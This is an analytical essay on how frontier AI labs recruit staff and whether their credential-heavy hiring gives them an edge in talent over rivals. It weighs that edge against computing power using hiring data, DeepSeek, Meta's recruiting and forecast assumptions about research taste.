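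Such a snapshot also goes out of date quickly. TrueUp, which takes its staff figures from workforce.ai, puts OpenAI at 7,000 employees, 90% more than a year earlier. At least 47% of them must therefore have joined within the year (own calculation).

A list from another data firm, Harmonic, shows a similar pattern. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reports that the ten universities supplying most of OpenAI's staff were all in the United States, with Stanford and the University of California at the top.

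Neither ranking adjusts for how many computer science students a university admits. Suppose one university produces 1,000 computer science graduates a year and 50 of them end up at a lab, while another produces 100 and sends 10. The first ranks far higher, but a graduate of the second is twice as likely to work at the lab. Location probably matters too, because Stanford and Berkeley are close to OpenAI's head office in San Francisco.

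The rankings also don't make clear which degree they count, which could matter because many researchers take a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another. The Carnegie Endowment studied more than 10,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 40% of the total. Of these, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, while 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. The study classifies researchers by first degree, so it would count someone with a first degree from Peking University and a doctorate from Stanford as Chinese talent. A ranking of OpenAI's staff could list the same person under Stanford.

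The study shows that a list of ten American universities poorly describes where the people who publish leading AI research studied. It can't show where frontier lab staff studied, because most of the authors it covers don't work at those labs.

A study by researchers at Harvard Business School and INSEAD compared start-ups that build their products and processes around AI with conventional ones. Burleigh (2026), in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, reports that the AI start-ups employed about 15% fewer entry-level workers, and that their staff were more likely to hold advanced degrees and to come from prestigious employers and institutions. The AI start-ups also raised about 20% more capital per employee, which could mean that their staff are more productive, or only that investors like AI companies and famous names. Burleigh gives no sample size,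 and most such firms are very different from a company with thousands of employees that trains its own large models.

### Researchers, engineers and salespeople

AI labs employ people in very different jobs, which a single company-wide figure doesn't show. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the labs' open positions in March 2026 by type of job. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers use the products, made up 31% and 28% respectively. These are percentages of adverts rather than employees, and one advert may lead to several hires or none. Still, a growing share of the people counted in any ranking of universities by number of OpenAI employees probably do no research.

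Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* summarises the most detailed count of engineers, for which a researcher collected 5,306 LinkedIn profiles naming Anthropic as the current employer and identified 1,680 people in engineering jobs. Only 13.7% of these engineers had a doctorate. Stanford was the most common university, with 144 people (8.6%), and Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon together accounted for about a quarter. The other three-quarters could include graduates of other elite universities, such as Harvard or Cambridge.

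These engineers had a median of 12.2 years of previous engineering experience, and only 50 of the 1,680 had less than three years. About 40% listed a background in infrastructure, the systems that keep large numbers of computers working together. Only 3.3% listed experience in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour.

Doctorates are much more common in research jobs. *anthropic talent report*, a recruiter's document from January 2026 about hiring research engineers for London, gives a figure of 46% for the Anthropic team it examined. That team was small and the document is a weak source, but the contrast with 13.7% is plausible, because research engineers run experiments and many of them learned how during a doctorate. The two groups are hard to separate. About 80% of the engineers in the LinkedIn count had the same job title, "member of technical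 staff", so whoever sorted the profiles had to guess who did what. No comparable figure seems to exist for research scientists at any frontier lab, although a doctorate probably matters most for them.

Google was by far the largest previous employer of Anthropic's engineers. It was also the largest source of OpenAI's hires, at about a quarter, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Nearly half of the people OpenAI hired over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft.

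This makes it harder to claim that the labs choose people for their degrees. Google has recruited from well-known universities for decades, so a lab that ignored degrees and hired experienced engineers from Google would still end up with many Stanford graduates. The degree might have helped an engineer get a first job at 22, and the lab might have hired them only for the twelve years of work that followed.

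### Finding candidates and testing them

OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a public discussion with two of the company's recruiting staff, describes its usual hiring process. "Sourcers" look for promising people, persuade them to interview and guide them through a first call and a technical screen. Recruiters then handle the final interviews and the offer. Sarah Warkov, the sourcer for the robotics team, was reviewing more than 1,000 applicants a month. She said the choice rarely depended on a single credential and that the best sign was having built something from start to finish.

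Warkov also searches the results of Rubik's Cube competitions for candidates, because many of the winners are clever. Nobody appears to have checked whether these rankings predict performance in robotics. But using them to find people is less risky than using them to reject people, since the candidates still have to pass the interviews.

For coding interviews, Warkov advises candidates to revise data structures and algorithms and to practise explaining their reasoning aloud. Candidates write code in a simple online editor without the autocomplete and debugging tools they would have at work. The format is much closer to a programming contest than to the job, but conditions are similar for every candidate.

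Researchers can also get hired through published work. Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after developing Muon, a method for training neural networks, and releasing it as open-source code and a blog post instead of a conference paper. Jordan had also run a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, so anyone could check that Muon worked. An employer learns more from a result like that than from a line on a CV, but only some kinds of research can be timed this way.

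Labs also recruit established academics, such as the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. The lab can read decades of their work, so it has little need to test them. Companies throughout the technology industry commonly hire through referrals from current employees, but the labs don't seem to publish how many people they hire that way. If existing staff mostly recommend people they studied with, referrals would reproduce the lab's current mix of universities.

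Anthropic had few engineers with less than six years' experience, and most of them had already passed a hard selection elsewhere. Half of these 172 had interned at companies such as Meta, Google and DeepMind or at leading quantitative trading firms, according to Machine Heart. Another 9%, or about 15 people, had moved from jobs at trading firms, often with silver medals from the informatics Olympiad and very high ratings on the contest site Codeforces. About 6% had held fellowships in AI safety research. The group from trading firms is too small to be typical even of these young engineers, though Machine Heart describes the typical young recruit as an MIT graduate with an Olympiad silver.

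### A residency without a degree requirement

OpenAI's residency is the clearest case of a frontier lab dropping credentials as a formal requirement. In *Residency 2026*, the advert for this year's programme, OpenAI asks for strong technical ability and potential to grow "regardless of formal credentials". Residents spend six months in a research team with an experienced mentor, as full employees paid $18,300 a month.

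OpenAI has removed the degree requirement, but applicants must still be extremely proficient in programming, comfortable with advanced mathematics and able to complete complex projects alone. They take several technical assessments over a number of weeks. The advert gives Olympiads and hackathons as examples of proven problem solving, and lists competition awards among the preferred qualifications.

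*OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes Jackie Hehir, the manager of OpenAI's residency programme, who told an information session that the technical bar was "extremely high", with the same standard in mathematics and programming as for full-time staff. Nearly every resident who performs well gets a permanent offer, and everyone who had received one by then had accepted. These figures suggest that OpenAI is happy with the people it picks, but they don't show how residents later compare with colleagues hired in the usual way. OpenAI could find that out from its own records.

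Unlike an interview, a six-month trial lets OpenAI see how a person copes with vague goals, failed experiments and colleagues before deciding whether to keep them. But OpenAI can't use the trial to judge how well its entry tests work, because everyone in the trial has passed them.

The residency has become a small route into OpenAI. When the company announced it, with a first group due in April 2022, earlier mentorship programmes had supplied more than 20 full-time employees in three years, or one in six of its technical staff. By 2025 OpenAI was taking about 30 residents a year, equal to about 1% of the growth in its total staff, which was roughly 3,300 people in the latest year for which TrueUp gives figures (own calculation). The first share counts only technical staff and the second counts all staff, but the fall is too large for this difference to explain much of it.

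People selected under "no formal requirement" can still have formal training. According to OpenAI, Hart Andrin, a former resident who became a research scientist, had a background in mathematics and came from quantitative research at hedge funds. Christine McLeavey, who came through the earlier programmes and went on to manage a research team, is often described as a classical pianist who taught herself AI from online courses, but she also had a physics degree from Princeton.

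### Advice to leave university early

In November 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the reasoning model o1, said on a podcast that promising students should drop out and join the labs now. He called this his most controversial opinion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He expects rapid progress over the next two years, as AI increasingly helps to develop better AI. On that view, a student who stays to graduate may miss the most important period.

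Brown said he had hired people who left before their final year and that they had performed exceptionally well. This is good evidence that a degree certificate isn't necessary for the work, but much weaker evidence for the advice, because Brown was describing people whom a frontier lab had already chosen, presumably after difficult interviews. The sample leaves out students who dropped out and failed to get such a job. It also doesn't show that his recruits did better than they would have done a year later with a degree. Brown has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and, when asked about this, said he had studied before the current boom.

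If Anthropic is typical, labs may have few places for students who follow the advice, since only about 3% of its engineers have less than three years' experience. According to a copy of OpenAI's residency rules, residents can't be enrolled in any course, so a student must either leave or wait until about three months before finishing. A sensible student would want a job offer before leaving and the option of returning afterwards.

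### The test that Anthropic's models learned to pass

Anthropic has published the most informative account of a lab's hiring test, Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. It describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI software run faster on specialised chips. In late 2023 Anthropic was buying far more of these chips and didn't have enough performance engineers. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, received more good candidates than the usual interviews could handle, and spent two weeks writing the take-home test.

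The test was a short work sample. Candidates got a slow program and a simulated chip that resembled the real ones. They had to rewrite the program so that the chip could do many operations at once, and their score was the number of clock cycles the new version needed. The task did not depend on a single trick, and even a strong candidate could not finish all the possible improvements. It required no knowledge of deep learning. Candidates had four hours, worked in their own editor and could use AI, as they would at work.

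More than 1,000 people have taken a version of the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. The models kept catching up, as the table shows.

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| First version: find a bug, then speed up a program on a simulated chip, in four hours | Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all candidates |
| Second version: start from where Opus 4 struggled, in two hours | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result |
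| Trial version: rearrange data efficiently on a simulated chip | Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think |
| Third version: puzzles using a tiny and unusual set of instructions | Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried first, and Hume's colleagues could still beat it |

Even before Opus 4, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Anthropic's coding tool. With Opus 4.5, that became the best strategy for every candidate, so a score showed only that the candidate had access to the model.

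Hume considered banning AI but didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because employees use AI on the job. Another suggestion was to pass only candidates who clearly beat the model, but the model worked faster than they did. People usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, so a candidate trying to guide the model would always be behind it and might do best to watch it work.

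Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour human result at about 1,790 cycles, and reached 1,363 after many hours in an improved setup. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution with unlimited time was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so this may no longer be true.

The new puzzles are harder for AI to solve because they are unusual, which also makes them less like the job. Hume regrets losing the realism but thinks it "may be a luxury we no longer have". By then, Anthropic's performance engineers were spending more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that the model's code was correct. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. As models take over the parts of the job that are easy to score, tests of the remaining parts will be harder to write.

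#### Did the scores predict later work?

Hume calls the original test predictive. The main example is a candidate who scored substantially higher than everyone else in the first batch. Once hired, he immediately began speeding up important code, and he found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. They had little on their CVs, so a search for experienced candidates would probably have missed some of them.

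These are individual successes, and Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance. Even with full records, Anthropic would struggle to calculate a useful one. If it had hired 40 people through the test and found a correlation of 0.3, the true value among people like them could be from about zero to 0.56 (own calculation). Range restriction would also make the test look weaker than it is.

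For the third version, Hume reports that scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate. This is encouraging, but it compares scores only with what people had already done. If scores only repeated what a CV shows, Anthropic would not need a two-hour test. The test is most valuable when a candidate's score and CV disagree, as they did for those undergraduates, and only later performance can show which was right.

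### Famous people with and without credentials

At least two of OpenAI's founders won Olympiad medals. Wojciech Zaremba took silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2007 and later earned a doctorate. Greg Brockman took silver at the chemistry Olympiad in 2006, then left both Harvard and MIT without a degree. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research on the inner workings of neural networks, also has no university degree. Alec Radford, first author of OpenAI's original GPT paper, has no doctorate. One former OpenAI resident was a professional poker player.

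People arguing about credentials tell stories about both medallists and dropouts, often using the same names. Brockman, for example, fits both groups. He was admitted to two of the most selective universities in the world, so he passed their selection even though he skipped most of the training. Olah held a Thiel Fellowship, which is very hard to get and pays young people to leave university or not to start.

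OpenAI is now so large that anyone could compile a long list of medallists on its staff, or of employees who never went to university. Fifty people would be 0.7% of its staff (own calculation), and a list of them would not show how they compared with the other applicants or the rest of the staff.

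## Does elite hiring show that a lab has the most productive people?

People who think the frontier labs' staff put them out of reach usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Labs hire from the top of academic and test rankings.
2. Those rankings pick out the most productive AI researchers.
3. Labs add no better information of their own.
4. Individual talent, more than computing power, data or organisation, decides a lab's output.

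Conclusion: the labs hold most of the best people, and outsiders cannot match them.

The second half of the conclusion depends on premise 4, because a lab could employ most of the best researchers and still lose to a rival with more chips. The argument also needs premise 3. If labs choose mostly on evidence other than the rankings, their employees' degrees and medals are no longer the reason to think those employees are good, even though a lab with better information than the rankings would presumably choose better people.

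### Premise 1: where the labs recruit

The first premise is roughly true. Graduates of a few universities are common at the labs, some of the youngest engineers have Olympiad medals, and the Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the labs as "hiring from the same small pool of researchers".

That pool seems to consist largely of people who already work at leading technology companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki, a data company that tracks research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. Of the tracked staff who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. For experienced recruits, the ranking that matters is probably the ranking of employers. Most of Anthropic's engineers are recruits of this kind, with long experience and no doctorate.

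Hiring from rivals makes sense, because few people elsewhere have had the chance to train a very large model. But it also means the labs' hiring decisions are not independent. If one lab overrates someone, the next lab may overrate them too because they worked there.

### Premise 2: a lab that hires the top 1%

No published study appears to have measured how well test ranks or degrees predict the productivity of AI researchers. The most closely related correlations, for Olympiad scores and for ability tests, were both about 0.3. Range restriction probably lowers the Olympiad correlation, so suppose the true correlation is 0.5.

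Suppose all 10,000 researchers in a field take the same test, and a lab hires the 100 best scorers. Only 13 of these recruits are among the field's 100 most productive researchers, so the lab has missed the other 87.

The best case for premise 2 is that 13 in 100 people inside the lab are in the top 1% for productivity, compared with fewer than one in 100 outside it, so its staff will probably be a pleasure to work with. But the lab doesn't employ most of the top 1%. To hire half of them using the test alone, it would have to hire everyone in the top tenth of test scores, or 1,000 people, about 950 of whom would not be in the top 1% for productivity (own calculation).

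Large companies can get a big share of the best people just by hiring many people. Zeki counts 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at its ten companies. If those companies employed a third of everyone in the field, they would have about a third of the best researchers even if they hired at random.

### Premise 3: what labs learn for themselves

Labs can also judge candidates by their past work and by trial periods. Suppose the lab in the example adds a score for each researcher's track record, which correlates at 0.6 with later productivity and at 0.3 with the test. It could then give the best 1,000 people a six-month trial and keep 100 of them. Suppose the combined evidence, including the trial, correlates at 0.8 with later productivity.

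| What the lab uses to choose 100 people | Correlation with later productivity | Top 100 researchers hired | Top 100 researchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.5 | 13 | 87 |
| Test and track record | 0.69 | 26 | 74 |
| Test, track record and trial | 0.8 | 38 | 62 |

(Own calculations, assuming bell curves. The correlations are invented and probably generous.)

Better information triples the number of top researchers the lab finds, but the lab still misses most of them. If it paid the same salaries as OpenAI's residency, the 1,000 trials would cost about $110 million in salaries (own calculation). Meta allegedly offered about as much to individual researchers. Persuading people with secure jobs to accept a trial would be a bigger problem than the cost.

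The strongest argument for premise 3 is that a lab's extra information may be of little use. Unstructured interviews predict performance poorly, and no lab has published a correlation between its own hiring scores and later work. But labs also use work samples and published research, and people who move between labs can tell their new employer which former colleagues were good. So the premise is probably false. If so, the labs' staff may be better than their degrees suggest, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

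#### What very high pay tells us

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as a typical postdoc. This gap might suggest that the labs know the top earners are ten times as good as most of their colleagues.

The essay explains why this need not be true. When one person's work reaches a huge market, and several slightly worse people cannot replace them, a small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in pay. Suppose a lab has enough chips for ten large experiments. A superstar would get insights from three, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers may not help much if they all find the same two insights. The third insight could improve a product with nearly a billion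 users, so the lab might reasonably pay the superstar far more than 1.5 times what it pays a very good researcher.

Besides ability, the money may also pay for top researchers' knowledge of the results of expensive experiments that a rival has not run, and for managing teams, which many of them do. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly, so it is unclear how much of the pay gap reflects it.

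### Premise 4: talent and computing power

The Carnegie Endowment calls the race to build better models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". The superstar example gives the best reason to agree, because if every lab is short of computing power, the lab whose researchers choose better experiments will learn more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, which scores research taste by computing time, is based on the same idea.

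*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the premise. It compares the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates how much of each score came from training compute (the total calculation used to train the model), progress shared across the industry, the company, and anything particular to that model.

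For the best models, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of performance. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences in performance, while which company built the model explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. Shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient over the period. Good ideas from the labs' best people often spread to everyone else, which also matters for the claim that outsiders can't keep up.

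The company's share includes the effects of data and learning from other models, as well as the contribution of its staff. By this estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek is more likely to come from specialising in small models trained on carefully chosen and artificially generated text than from having researchers who were 26 times as good. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for company and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

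#### Why compute doesn't settle it

The result for the best models is weaker evidence against the importance of talent than it looks. All the leading developers employ very good researchers, so differences in talent among them may be too small to explain much, even if nobody could build a leading model without such researchers. This is range restriction again, among companies instead of job candidates.

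A company's compute also partly reflects its earlier success in hiring, because investors give money for chips to teams they believe in. More compute then helps the company hire, since researchers told Axios that access to computing power was one of the things they cared about most. The study also counts the compute used to train each released model but leaves out the many smaller experiments that came first, where research taste would save the most compute.

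The starting point probably also exaggerates the importance of compute. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues report that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, but the increase would be much smaller if measured from GPT-4.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as it stands, but the opposite claim, that talent hardly matters, doesn't follow from the data either.

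### DeepSeek's researchers

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most often cited counterexample to the idea that the labs have a monopoly on talent. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that the company said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked at the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers and found usable records for 211. Of the 201 whose past employers or universities were known, 111 (55%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and only 49 had ever been affiliated with an American one.

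The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share whose careers had been entirely in China had hardly changed, at 53.5%. A core group of 31 people worked on all seven, which suggests an unusually stable team.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a company can build a strong model without recruiting mainly from Stanford or MIT, but much weaker evidence against elite credentials in general. Many DeepSeek authors had links to Peking University, Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which are among the most selective and prestigious institutions in China but would not appear in a ranking of American universities.

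Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek's researchers were young unknowns. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card. The median for DeepSeek's core group was 501, but it's unfair to OpenAI to compare DeepSeek's most committed researchers with everyone on OpenAI's list. DeepSeek's author lists also include data annotators and business staff, not just researchers.

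By 2026 the median citation count for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681. The rise is partly a result of the company's success, because many researchers cited its 2025 papers. Using those citations to explain why DeepSeek succeeded would therefore reverse cause and effect.

The database has probably also confused a few researchers with other people of the same name. The American affiliations it lists for the authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell company, though some of these may be genuine. Such errors would make the group look more international than it was, and could distort the citation figures in either direction.

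DeepSeek had plenty of computing power too. The widely cited $6 million covers only the final training run of its V3 model, and outside experts put the cost of its computing closer to half a billion dollars. The company shows that outsiders can come close to the leading labs with strong researchers and a lot of chips. It also knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible, which probably made its own easier to build.

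### What Meta's money bought

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. To recruit talent it lacked, Meta offered researchers at rival labs packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

Within weeks, in August, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was reorganising its AI staff again, with executives expected to leave and at least one team closing. The Decoder described the new star team as working almost entirely apart from the rest of the company. One member, Rishabh Agarwal, left even though he praised the team's "talent and compute density". A year later, Axios reported that several of the prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI.

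Still, the money did attract people. In 2025, Meta hired three research and advanced engineering staff for every one who left. In April 2026 it was still recruiting from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each departure and Anthropic 22, but these ratios partly reflect how fast each company was growing. A company that doubles its staff will have far more arrivals than departures even if its employees are as likely to leave as those elsewhere.

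More than a year after Meta's hiring spree, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of general capability came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta had a great deal of both talent and compute, so this result counts against the view that either one decides everything. Poor organisation is a plausible explanation, and would fit the finding that stock analysts did worse after leaving their teams behind. But Meta was already behind when it began recruiting, and it might have fallen further back without the new researchers. We can't tell which explanation is right from one company over one year.

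Google may soon provide the opposite test, of what happens when a lab loses top researchers. In the summer of 2026 it lost Jeff Dean, its long-time chief scientist; Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models; and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, but it kept its chips and most of its staff. If a few top researchers determine a lab's output, Gemini should start to fall behind, though rivals' gains and Google's reorganisation will make the result hard to interpret.

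### How much better are the best researchers?

How much better the best human researchers are than typical ones also matters for forecasts of what happens when AI takes over AI research. If the gap is small, an AI that matches the best researchers will add less than if the gap is huge.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher, meaning that each experiment they choose is worth 3.7 times as much. Between those two points, taste follows a lognormal curve, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.53 (own calculation).

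There is little evidence for the number. The team says that only some of the model's parameters come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Jaffe and Sherburn describe the taste parameters in such forecasts as expert judgement. In a discussion below the forecast, a team member cites a survey of 12 people to support the shape of the curve, but advises readers to take it with "a huge grain of salt".

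The number is still reasonable compared with other evidence. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of output in professional jobs at 48% of the average. If output follows a lognormal curve, the 99.9th percentile would be about 4.1 times the median. If a fifth of computer science professors write half the papers, the same calculation gives about 13 times the median, though differences in group size probably inflate this (own calculations).

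TasteVal is a more direct but limited check. If the forecast is right, the best of three randomly chosen experts should have about 1.4 times the taste of the middle one (own calculation). But Jaffe and Sherburn don't publish the typical gap between their experts, and a sample of 24 would reveal almost nothing about the best person in a thousand anyway.

#### Why the number matters

Small changes in this assumption have large effects above the human range. One milestone in the forecast is a "superintelligent AI researcher", which exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, that gap is a factor of 3.7, and the AI has about 51 times (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7) the taste of a median researcher. With a gap of 2, it would have 8 times the median's taste, and with a gap of 13, about 2,200 times (own calculations, ignoring the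 model's upper limit on taste). AI 2027's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* defined the milestone in much the same way.

The model's results also depend on how quickly AI's taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate they had measured into a 2026 version of the model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

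The forecast also averages taste across a lab's researchers. A reader objected that the best people probably count for more than a simple average implies, because they set the direction for everyone else. A member of the team replied that they had meant to change the averaging but had run out of time. If the simple average is right, and the same spread applies to the whole field, a lab that hired the top 1% by test would have about 1.7 times the average taste of a lab that hired at random. Perfect selection would give 2.9 times (own calculation). That advantage is valuable, but a rival with three times as many chips might well offset it.

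### Technical credentials and judgement about risk

Researchers who build AI see new models first, which gives them one big advantage in judging its dangers and its effects on society. Frazier and Chandar (2026) note in their essay *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. For the median researcher there, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Somebody who has watched this happen may well have a better idea of what is coming than a professor who has only used older chatbots.

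Some questions, such as whether a model can break out of a test environment, clearly require technical skill. Questions about unemployment, elections or how governments will react require knowledge of economics, law and politics, and a mathematics medal or a doctorate in machine learning isn't evidence of that knowledge.

Technical experts can give inconsistent answers even about the future of AI. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. METR (2025) treated forecasting as a separate skill in its small survey about faster AI progress, which included ten "superforecasters" as well as eight specialists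 in AI forecasting.

Selection also affects opinions. People who think a lab's work is too dangerous are less likely to apply and more likely to leave, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the work is safe. Many of those who remain also own shares in the company. They may still be right, but their selection and financial interest are good reasons to want knowledgeable people outside the labs as well. Frazier and Chandar worry that there will soon be too few such people outside the labs, because the labs are hiring professors and students away from universities.
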